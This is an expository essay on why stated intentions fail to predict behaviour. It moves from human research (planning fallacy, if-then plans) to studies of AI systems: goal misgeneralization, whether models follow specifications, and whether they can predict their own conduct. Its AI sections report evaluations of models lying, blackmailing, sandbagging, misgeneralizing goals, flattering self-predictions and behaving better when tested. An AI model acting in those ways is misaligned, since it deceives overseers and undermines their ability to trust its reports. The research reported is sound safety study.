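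Jekauc and colleagues cite research in which about half of the variation in intentions to be active, and more than three quarters of the variation in daily activity, came from day-to-day changes within the same person. In another study, such changes accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in daily intentions. So a questionnaire that someone fills in once may describe an intention she no longer has by the end of the week.

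### How intentions lapse

Many people who don't do what they intended say that they forgot. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) describes a study in which some participants didn't examine their breasts for signs of cancer, though they had intended to. Of these, 70 per cent said they had forgotten. Some may have had other reasons, since forgetting is an easy excuse. But people do forget quickly even when they have no reason to make excuses. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot to do something they had intended to do just five seconds earlier, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention.

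Present bias can't explain these lapses, because nothing more tempting had come along. In other cases people remember the plan but haven't made the preparations it requires, or miss a brief opportunity while still deciding how to act. They may also have second thoughts, especially if they made the plan when they were calm and well fed and have to carry it out when they are neither.

### Flowers, votes and spilled puzzles

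People can allow for all this when they predict their own behavior. The cyclist who doubts that he will remember the bookshop intends to stop there but doesn't forecast that he will. Most people allow for too little, according to *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013). The review draws heavily on experiments in which Dunning, Nicholas Epley and others asked students what they and other students would do, and then recorded what happened.

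| | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actually did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students were also too optimistic about others, but much less so. For voting, the students who made predictions about others had read a little about a particular person, such as how interested she was in the election.

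In one of the voting studies, people's predictions of whether they would vote had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did. Students who had only five pieces of information about a person predicted almost as well, at 0.48.

An experiment with a spilled jigsaw suggests where people's predictions about themselves go wrong. Students learned that a research assistant would drop a box of puzzle pieces in front of someone who was either alone or in a group of three. They predicted that 72 per cent of other people would help if alone and 50 per cent in a group, but put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent in both cases. When the researchers staged the accident, 50 per cent of people who were alone helped, compared with 23 per cent in a group. The students had expected too much help from others, but they were nearly right about how much a group would reduce it, although they didn't expect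 a group to affect their own behaviour.

All these acts are admirable, so some students may have exaggerated to make a good impression. But people are also too optimistic about when they will finish an essay or paint a living room, and a wish to impress is a less plausible explanation for those forecasts.

### Strong intentions and known obstacles

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that people forecast what they will do mainly from how strongly they currently intend to do it. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes one of the experiments behind this idea, in which participants estimated how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research project. Some of them learned that their help was crucial, not merely useful. This strengthened their intentions and raised their forecasts, but it had little effect on how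 many took part. A reminder just before the survey began had little effect on the forecasts but a substantial effect on how many took part.

Poon and colleagues tested whether people overestimate their follow-through because they don't think about what might get in their way. They asked 211 shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish a home or gardening project within 30 days. Those who first rated the obstacles and the other demands on their time gave forecasts no lower than everyone else's. Among the 130 shoppers reached later, the average forecast had been 92 per cent, but 75 per cent said they had finished. Of those who had been 100 per cent sure, 85 per cent had finished.

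The gap was wider in a telephone survey that asked people about household projects and leisure activities they hadn't started but hoped to complete within three months. On average, they gave themselves a 67 per cent chance, but 31 per cent succeeded. They rated the obstacles about the same three months later, so they hadn't underrated them at the start. Participants aged 40 or over overestimated their chances by 38 percentage points, and younger ones by 33.

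Poon and colleagues conclude that people see the obstacles but still treat a strong intention as a better guide to what they will do than it is. The telephone survey supports this, because people's forecasts rose more steeply with the strength of their intentions than their success did. The evidence from the store is weaker, because nearly 80 per cent of the shoppers rated their intention as high as possible, which left few shoppers with weaker intentions to compare them with.

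### The planning fallacy

People's forecasts of when they will finish something have a similar bias. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it the planning fallacy, which is being confident that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their last term when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, they expected to take another 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

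The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Fewer than half finished by that date.

Still, students who expected to take longer usually did, so the forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times. A supervisor who knew about the bias could have predicted those times fairly well by adding three weeks to each forecast. A correlation can therefore be high even when most people don't do what they said, which is another reason not to read the 0.53 correlation for intentions as a rate of follow-through.

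A second study covered ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, students were 74 per cent sure they would finish their academic work by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37 per cent of it by then. Buehler and colleagues told some of the students that their predictions would be checked. This didn't make them any less optimistic, so a wish to look efficient probably isn't the main cause of the optimism.

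Many of the academic tasks had a deadline, about 13 days away on average. The students expected to finish in 6 days but took 11, so the deadline would have been a better forecast than their plans.

In a third study, students said their thoughts aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 7 per cent were about past projects, and only 3 per cent were about possible problems. When the researchers asked about an earlier project that had run late, the students tended to blame something temporary and outside themselves. Someone who thinks her last essay was late because her computer broke has no reason to expect the next one to be late.

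In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by having students relate their past experience to their current forecast. Thinking about obstacles didn't help the hardware shoppers in this way, perhaps because people can list only the obstacles they foresee, whereas their past experience also reflects unforeseen ones, such as burst pipes and surprise visitors.

### When other people predict better

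Observers in the same research made more use of a student's past, but they erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how long the work would take. Dunning suggests that outsiders tend to predict better than the person herself when they know her well and the matter is important to her. For example, roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last. Ratings from supervisors and colleagues predicted trainee surgeons' final exam results better than the trainees' own ratings did.

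Colleagues' ratings also predicted early promotion in the US Navy better than officers' own ratings did. This evidence is weaker, because promotion depends partly on what other people think of an officer. People still have an advantage in judging their own feelings that others can't see, such as doubt or anxiety.

The bias may also depend on upbringing. At a summer school on Mallorca, British children gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while Spanish children gave away about as many as predicted. Both groups accurately predicted how much other children would give.

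Dunning recommends asking what other people would do in the same situation, or letting someone who knows a little about you make the forecast. The runner can do part of this alone by imagining that a colleague with her record has said he will run at seven on a cold Monday. She may then be less confident about her own plan.

### Asking can change the answer

A forecast can also change the behaviour it predicts. In 1980 the American psychologist Steven Sherman reported that people overestimated how willing they would be to do favours such as collecting for a charity. But those who had made a forecast later agreed more often than people who had not made one. Sherman called such errors self-erasing, because making the forecast brought people's behaviour closer to it. The contrary runner instead acts against the forecast her friend sends her.

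Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists now call the question-behaviour effect. Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported in 1993 that people bought more cars and computers after a survey about their buying plans. *Promoting the Return of Lapsed Blood Donors* (2014), by Godin, Germain and colleagues, cites examples from blood donation and cancer screening. Their own trial with people who had stopped giving blood suggests that asking about intentions can work as well as having people make a detailed plan.

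The evidence on voting is less consistent. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that students were more likely to vote if someone had asked them to predict whether they would. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) repeated the experiment with many more people and found no clear effect. A 2006 meta-analysis of health studies found that asking had a small to medium effect, and later meta-analyses have generally found a small one.

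The effect is too small to close a gap as wide as the one for daffodils. Asking the students may have led a few more of them to buy one, and if so, the gap would have been even wider had nobody asked. The effect also means that the runner's friend helps a little by asking on Sunday whether she will run, even if the friend doesn't believe the answer.

### If-then plans

A more reliable way to help the runner is to have her form what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. It names a situation and what she will do in it, such as "If it is seven, then I put on my shoes." This would be a new row in the behavioural table that described her mornings, which she writes in advance and then tries to make true.

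In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of whether planning when, where and how to act helps people achieve their goals. People who made such a plan did better than people who only had the intention, by 0.65 standard deviations on average. On a bell curve, this would put the average planner ahead of about 74 per cent of those without a plan. By 2024 researchers had pooled 642 tests, and the average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and were already highly motivated.

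Sheeran and Webb explain that the plan makes the situation easier to notice and links it closely to the response, so that the person can act without thinking it over. The plan resembles a habit, but it can be set up in one evening. It helps people who would otherwise forget, and it also suits someone like the runner, who tends to decide against running whenever she thinks about it in bed. But she has to choose the situation carefully. If she usually sleeps past seven, "if the alarm rings, then I put my feet on the floor" is a better plan than one about shoes.

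Keeping track of progress helps as well. Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 138 programmes that got people to check their progress. On average, the programmes changed behaviour by 0.40 standard deviations, and they worked better when people wrote their progress down or made it public. Few people track their progress unprompted, perhaps because they would rather not know how they are doing.

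### Which plans to rely on

According to Sheeran and Webb, the best sign that a person will carry out an intention is that it stays the same over time. Researchers measure this by asking twice and comparing the answers. Stability is a better sign than how certain the person says she is, and in one study of healthy eating, stable intentions were still a better guide to behaviour six years later. The runner's friend could ask on Wednesday and again on Sunday, and rely less on the plan if the answer has changed.

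The plan should also be specific. "I'm going to exercise more" is hard to compare with anything a person later does. Jekauc and colleagues recommend that researchers measure intentions and behaviour that match in action, target, context and time. If someone says every day that she intends to go to Friday's fitness class, researchers can check on Friday whether she went. Part of the gap between intentions and behaviour in older studies may come from asking people about exercise in general and then counting their minutes in one week. Specific goals also lead to better performance than a resolution to do one's best.

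Past behaviour helps predict what people will do, but psychologists have disagreed about whether it explains anything. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, quote Icek Ajzen's objection that it isn't illuminating to say a person arrives on time because she tends to be punctual. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but a friend deciding when to leave to meet her only needs to predict when she will arrive.

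Sheeran and colleagues found that intentions predict behaviour best when people have a moderate amount of experience with it. When people have done something a few times, they know what they are committing themselves to, and their intentions become steadier and more accurate. Once they have done it so often that it is automatic, they tend to do it whatever they intend. A plan that goes against an old habit therefore deserves particular doubt, since the runner may turn off her alarm on a dark morning before she has thought about her plan.

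People carry out more of their intentions when the act is easy and they have the time, money and skill for it. It is less clear whether believing they are in control also matters. Sheeran and Webb found no consistent effect across behaviours. But in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022) found that people who felt more in control were more likely to act on their intentions to exercise. The same was true of people who had few competing goals, expected to regret not exercising, or thought of themselves as people who exercise.

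That last finding has an exception. When someone forms an intention because she wants to be a certain kind of person, and other people notice it, she becomes less likely to carry it out. Sheeran and Webb's explanation is that she already feels like that kind of person. If the runner tells a dinner party that she has taken up running, she may feel like a runner before she has gone for a run.

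## What does a declared objective tell us about a trained system's behaviour?

The runner's friend can compare what the runner announces with what she does, and people who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems can likewise compare declarations about a system with its behaviour. A company may publish what it trained a system to do and how it wants the system to behave, and a system that writes text will answer questions about its own values. Researchers can test these declarations more thoroughly than a friend can test a runner's, because they can put a system in the same situation hundreds of times without it remembering earlier trials.

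### How training produces a policy

Most of the recent tests concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. A language model takes some text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. After "The runner set her alarm for half past," it might give "six" a probability of 0.4 and "seven" 0.2. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

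The probabilities depend on adjustable values inside the model, often billions of them. Training adjusts these values automatically. At first, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that comes next in an existing text, and changes the values slightly to make that word more likely. The quantity that training increases or reduces is called the training objective. At this stage, it is the error in predicting the next word.

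Developers then usually continue training the model with a different objective. The model writes answers, people or another program score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Learning from scores is called reinforcement learning, and developers can also use it to train programs to play games.

At the end of training, the system has a policy, which is the rule it has actually learned for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. Nobody writes this rule down, so people learn about it mostly by observing what the system does. Many recent models also write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The same policy produces this reasoning, so it is also behaviour, and researchers have to test separately whether the model then does what it has written.

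Three kinds of declaration are easy to confuse:

- the training objective, which the developers choose;
- a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, in which a company describes how its models should behave;
- the values or preferences that the system's own answers express.

Similarly, a driving school could show you the examiner's marking scheme, the Highway Code and a questionnaire in which a pupil describes herself as patient. All three are relevant to how she will drive in fog, but you would still want to watch her drive in it.

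### Two policies with the same score

The training objective is the most precise of these declarations, but it can leave much of a system's behaviour undetermined. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Each level had a new layout, so the program could not succeed by memorising moves, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

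The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

| What the program might have learned | Points with the coin at the end | Points with the coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Run to the end | 10 | 0, unless it hits the coin by accident |

Both rules earned the same points in every training level, so someone who knew the objective exactly and had watched the whole of training still couldn't have told which rule the program was following. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce whichever rule is easier to learn, and running right seems easier than looking for a coin.

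They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system keeps its skills in a new kind of situation but scores badly because it appears to pursue something other than the intended objective. To separate this from plain incompetence, such as a program falling into the first pit in the game, they compare two explanations of the system's moves: that it is acting to obtain some reward, or that it is following a rule with no aim. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the first explanation makes the observed moves more probable.

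"Run to the end" is a hypothesis about the policy. The program might have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and the researchers had to run further experiments before concluding that moving right was the better explanation.

A score alone can also mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes a trained program that got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while the comparison program got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained program ran past the coin instead of seeking it out. It may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

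More varied training can fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much better at going for it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. But a little variety helped less in a maze where the program had to find a piece of cheese. If the cheese was always near the top right corner in training, the program kept relying on the corner unless the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

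It is also hard to know in advance which kind of variety is needed. Langosco and colleagues trained another program to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In training, the program could meet the objective by following either colour or shape, and the developers might not have thought of the difference until they saw the gem.

A policy is like the table of the runner's mornings, and training checks only the rows that come up. These game-playing programs are far simpler than a modern language model, so they can show that such failures happen but not how often. Studies have since found unintended tendencies in language models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, note that models' repeated choices between two outcomes often imply preferences their trainers did not intend, such as valuing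 people of some nationalities above others.

### Behaviour under written instructions

A written specification can cover situations that never came up in training. But it affects behaviour only through training or the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. If a company scores answers by how well they fit its specification, "follow the specification" and "write what the scorer likes" may earn the same score, much as the two rules in CoinRun did. Companies therefore also have to test the finished model.

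It is easier to measure how closely a model follows an instruction when the instruction contains numbers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models simplified medical cases, in which the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 5 and deferring costs 0.4, and the patient has a 20 per cent chance of being ill:

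- diagnosing the illness costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average;
- ruling it out costs 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average;
- deferring costs 0.4, so it is the best choice.

If the penalty for a missed illness were only 1, ruling it out would carry an average penalty of 0.2 and would be the best choice. An observer who knows what probability the model assigns to the illness can therefore use many of its decisions to infer the penalties that best explain them. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities and the decisions separately, then fitted the penalties.

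When the prompt specified which costs a model should use, the model's decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's fitted costs moved away from the instructed ones in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

Other instructions describe priorities in words. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, told three models what to care about and then had them play games against a scripted partner. They used 24 profiles, including one that cared only about the environment, and three games:

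- in the first, players decide how much to put into a common fund that benefits both of them;
- in the second, they contribute to avoid a possible shared loss;
- in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

The weights that best explained the models' choices broadly matched the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 across the three games, but the exact balance was less reliable. When models were told to care only about the environment, which corresponds to a weight of 1, the average fitted weight was 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss but only 0.42 in the one about a shared resource. Instructions to give money a weight of a third or a half led to nearly the same behaviour, with fitted weights of 0.47 and 0.48. Someone who knows the instruction can therefore expect the model to lean the intended way, but can't count on a precise trade-off.

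### Asking a model about its values

A company that can't read the policy might ask the model which costs it uses. Yamin and colleagues asked this both in general and about particular cases, but did not ask the model to forecast its decisions. They then checked how often the reported costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, implied the decision it had made.

| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
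|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Guessing at random among the three options would match a third of the decisions, and the reports from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than that. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The researchers derived the fitted costs from the same decisions they were trying to match, which gives those costs an unfair advantage. Even so, Llama's reports about particular cases did almost as well, which suggests that the quality of such reports varies a good deal between models.

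Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotion regulation in 25 models. They turned questionnaire items into statements about giving advice, such as recommending that someone in a quarrel imagine how the other person feels, and the models rated their agreement from 1 to 7. For each statement, the researchers also wrote short dilemmas with two possible actions, one that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked that each dilemma was a fair test.

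In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked her savings or her work schedule. Everyone who judged it preferred waiting, but the model Grok 4 recommended booking at once. A model that usually recommends caution might make an exception when the answer seems obvious, so the researchers limited the main comparison with the self-ratings to dilemmas on which people disagreed.

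All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A careful person might also choose the impulsive action about half the time in dilemmas that divide everyone, so this is limited evidence that the self-ratings were wrong. Stronger evidence is that the self-ratings often failed to show which models were more impulsive. When a single model agreed more strongly with a statement, it also didn't reliably give more advice that fitted the statement, and for several traits it tended to give less.

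The models' advice was easy to predict from earlier advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues put each dilemma to each model 20 times. Even when people were evenly divided, a model gave its more common answer over 91 per cent of the time on average. When they took one answer from each of ten models, at least 83 per cent of the answers agreed on average. So a few earlier answers, perhaps even from other models, would predict a model's advice better than the questionnaire would.

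The researchers told the models to choose one action and answer in no more than two sentences, because otherwise most models said that both options were possible. The results therefore apply to cases where a user insists on a clear recommendation, and a model's advice to her may differ from what it would do when acting for itself.

### Preferences that don't motivate

The general description that a questionnaire requires may be harder to get right than a choice between two definite outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman first asked seven models to make many such choices, for example between saving different numbers of people or animals, or between government policies. For each model, they gave every outcome a number, so that the larger the gap between two outcomes' numbers, the more likely the model was to choose the outcome with the higher number. These numbers correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of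 the choices that the researchers had not used to calculate them.

They then tested whether the preferences affected how well the models worked:

1. A model writes an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, as an entry in a competition.
2. The prompt promises that if the entry wins, a sponsor will fund a particular outcome.
3. The model does the same task again, but this time the outcome comes from the bottom third of its ranking instead of the top third.
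4. Three other language models compare the two entries without knowing what the sponsor promised.

If a preferred outcome worked as an incentive, the judges should have chosen the entry written for it more than half the time. They chose it 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Neither letting the models reason before they wrote the essay nor using larger gaps between the two outcomes made a difference.

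The models could write better when prompted differently. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without one. Entries from a model described as "world-class" at the task beat entries from a model described as "skilled" 61.2 per cent of the time. When the prize was money for a harmful cause, entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written for no prize. So the promised outcome could affect quality, at least when training had probably taught the models to avoid that outcome.

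*do llms have desires*, a post about this experiment, argues that people show what they value more by working harder for it, and that a choice between two options on a screen gives no opportunity to do this. Effort is a reasonable but demanding test of motivation. A conscientious translator might work equally well whichever charity received her fee, and that wouldn't show that she didn't care which it was. But the models, unlike her, had plainly not been doing their best, and even a promise to save 1,000 lives didn't improve their work.

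Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the same link at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Earlier studies had often told models to act in particular ways, so the models' behaviour might have reflected obedience rather than preference. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues found that preferences predicted which donations a model recommended and when it refused a request, but had mixed effects or none on how well it performed tasks. Recommending a donation is a choice between options, much like the choices that revealed the preferences. Knowing the preferences helped much less in predicting whether a model would write a better essay to obtain a donation, which is a different kind of act.

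### When a declaration has predicted behaviour

Even a choice between options can change when the chooser's own interests are involved. Abels and colleagues gave their three models 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment. When the prompt did not tell the models what to care about, their choices in these tests implied that they weighted a partner's payoff about as heavily as their own. In the games, the same models gave the partner's payoff almost no weight.

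The difference matters most in the game with the common fund. Suppose that each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to her and gives another 0.6 to her partner. By contributing a token, she loses 0.4 and he gains 0.6. A player who weighs both payoffs equally should contribute, because 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 is positive, while a player who cares only about herself should keep the token. From the tests, an observer would expect fairly even payoffs, but two of the three models kept far more for themselves. The gap remained in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

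Abels and colleagues estimated a model's priorities and habits, such as repeating its last move, from its behaviour in one game and used them to predict its choices in the others. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly. However, all the games were short and the models knew the rule their partner was following, so the method might do worse with an unpredictable partner.

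In these studies, a declared preference predicted behaviour best when the later situation posed nearly the same kind of choice. Declared priorities were more useful for telling apart very different profiles than for predicting an exact trade-off. Similarly, a training objective best predicts a system's behaviour when training included cases in which pursuing the objective and pursuing an easier substitute earned different scores. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins provided such cases.

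The prompt also has to stay similar, even in details that might seem irrelevant. Yamin and colleagues found that some models deferred almost every medical decision until the prompt included a probability of illness, even if it was the model's own earlier estimate. The models then made many more diagnoses, as though deferring now carried a larger penalty.

A change of role can matter even more. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that a model can have radically different preferences when it adopts a different persona. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which of two tasks it would choose. They found a pattern of activity that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted between prompts. So a model's stated preferences can be accurate when it states them but predict its choices poorly once a user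 has asked it to adopt another persona.

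## Can a language model say in advance how it will behave?

Asking a language model how it would respond to a particular situation is a more direct way to find out what it will do than asking what it values. Researchers can then put the model in that situation and check its answer. People can sometimes answer such questions about themselves better than a friend could, because they know what they have decided. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has any similar advantage over an outsider who has studied the model's past behavior.

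### Predicting a single answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later studies have built on and criticised. A model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and has to predict the second character of the response it would give. If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". In other questions, it predicts whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers ask for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could just respond as usual. The model also has to reply without a chain of thought.

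Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model could improve like this just by learning patterns in its record, as the runner's friend does by counting mornings. So the researchers also trained other models on the same record.

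| Whose answers | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so if success depended only on spotting patterns, it should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving at about 35 per cent. Binder and colleagues therefore think each model has privileged access to its own behaviour, meaning a source of information about itself that an outsider lacks even with the same record of that behaviour. The runner has this kind of access on Friday, when she has just decided to run and told nobody.

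"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) suggests that a model predicts a property of its answer by simulating itself, working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the property. This would explain a result with GPT-4o, which was trained further on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones only 21.7 per cent, although it had not been trained to predict the new ones. If it had been relying on a memorised record of its old answers, its predictions should have matched those better.

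Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. Even after training, models did no better than guessing at predicting the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. These responses are probably too long to simulate in one step. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change their own answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for Llama itself.

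*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the advantage. If two models have different training data or learn different things easily, those differences alone may let one predict itself better than the other can predict it. Similarly, a woman may guess her twin's taste in music better than a stranger can, without any access to her twin's mind. A model is even more similar to itself than to any other model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the study found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model predicting itself has no advantage beyond this similarity.

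### Predicting a tendency

Developers usually want to know something broader than the second letter of an answer, such as when a model is likely to lie. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations and twelve models from six companies. They counted three of the models twice, once with a chain of thought and once without. The evaluations covered:

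- factual knowledge and demographic bias;
- abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees;
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it carries more points;
- lying or using a forbidden tool under pressure;
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or handing the customer over to a human;
- harmful acts such as blackmail.

Each evaluation contains several situations. In the disagreement evaluation, each situation is an academic subject, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons correct answers in it. They then correlate these rates with the model's predictions. A model that predicts the same rate for every situation scores 0, because its predictions don't show where the behaviour is more common.

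| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
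| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so the question about AI agents in general seems to have worked about as well. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with its own behaviour and with that of the other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, which suggests that the predictions mostly describe how models behave in general.

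This result means little unless the models behave differently from one another, since otherwise they have nothing distinctive to predict. Only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in factual knowledge was specific to a model. In the airline tests the models differed a great deal, but their predictions from a description were still close to useless. They did poorly there even when shown the exact test material, though they saw only the start of a long conversation.

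When models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own behaviour contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not, mainly on the tests of bias and disagreement. Blandfort and Pawar note that this information need not come from self-knowledge, because a model might also gain it by reading the questions well.

### A flattering answer

Models did make more favorable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and models given the exact questions predicted rates 9 points lower. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. People similarly flatter themselves when they predict that they will buy a daffodil for charity. Blandfort and Pawar planned the comparison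 between models' predictions for themselves and for other agents only after seeing the test results, so it deserves a little more caution than their main findings.

The form of the answers suggests one reason for the difference. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of answers to the "would you" question were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent when the question was about AI agents in general. The "would you" question tended to produce a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the general question tended to produce an estimate of how often something happens. This resembles Anscombe's distinction between expressing an intention and estimating what will happen, whether or not a model has intentions. A user who asks "Would you lie to me?" may mistake a statement of policy for a forecast.

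The models might also have better information than they report. To test this, the researchers asked the smaller models only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so that they never had to admit to a particular one. The researchers worked out the rate for the sensitive behaviour by comparing lists with and without it. These predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' actual behaviour. This counts against the idea that the models were just avoiding an embarrassing answer, but doesn't rule out every form of withholding.

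Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.02 higher for the most advanced models than for the smaller ones. The range of uncertainty around that difference ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where the advanced models did improve, they seemed to get better at predicting AI assistants in general.

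The study has other limits. Some evaluations had as few as seven situations, and the models that used a chain of thought did so only at a low setting. Some of the safest models never misbehaved in certain tests, so there was no variation to predict. Models may also recognise a public test and behave better during it, which would make their measured behaviour a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

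### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to teach a model about its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how inclined they were to say yes. They measured this inclination by how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". After training, the models predicted this tendency much better. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from −0.17 to about 0.72.

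But the training also changed the tendency, by an average of 0.05 in Google's Gemma and 0.27 in Llama, so Llama's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model says yes to 60 per cent of a set of questions, and training it to report "60" makes it say yes to 70 per cent. If the developers measure it again and train it to report "70", the rate may move again. The report will be accurate only if the model still behaves as reported after being trained to give that report. The runner's friend has a similar problem, because the probability she announces has to remain accurate after the runner hears it. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round of training, so they did not test whether further rounds would make the report match the behaviour.

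The training helped only with particular topics. All four models became better at predicting their own demographic bias, but training also made three of them more typical, so outsiders could predict their bias better too. Some of the improvement in self-prediction remained after the researchers allowed for this. The models did not consistently improve at predicting their factual knowledge or whether they would give in to a user who disagrees.

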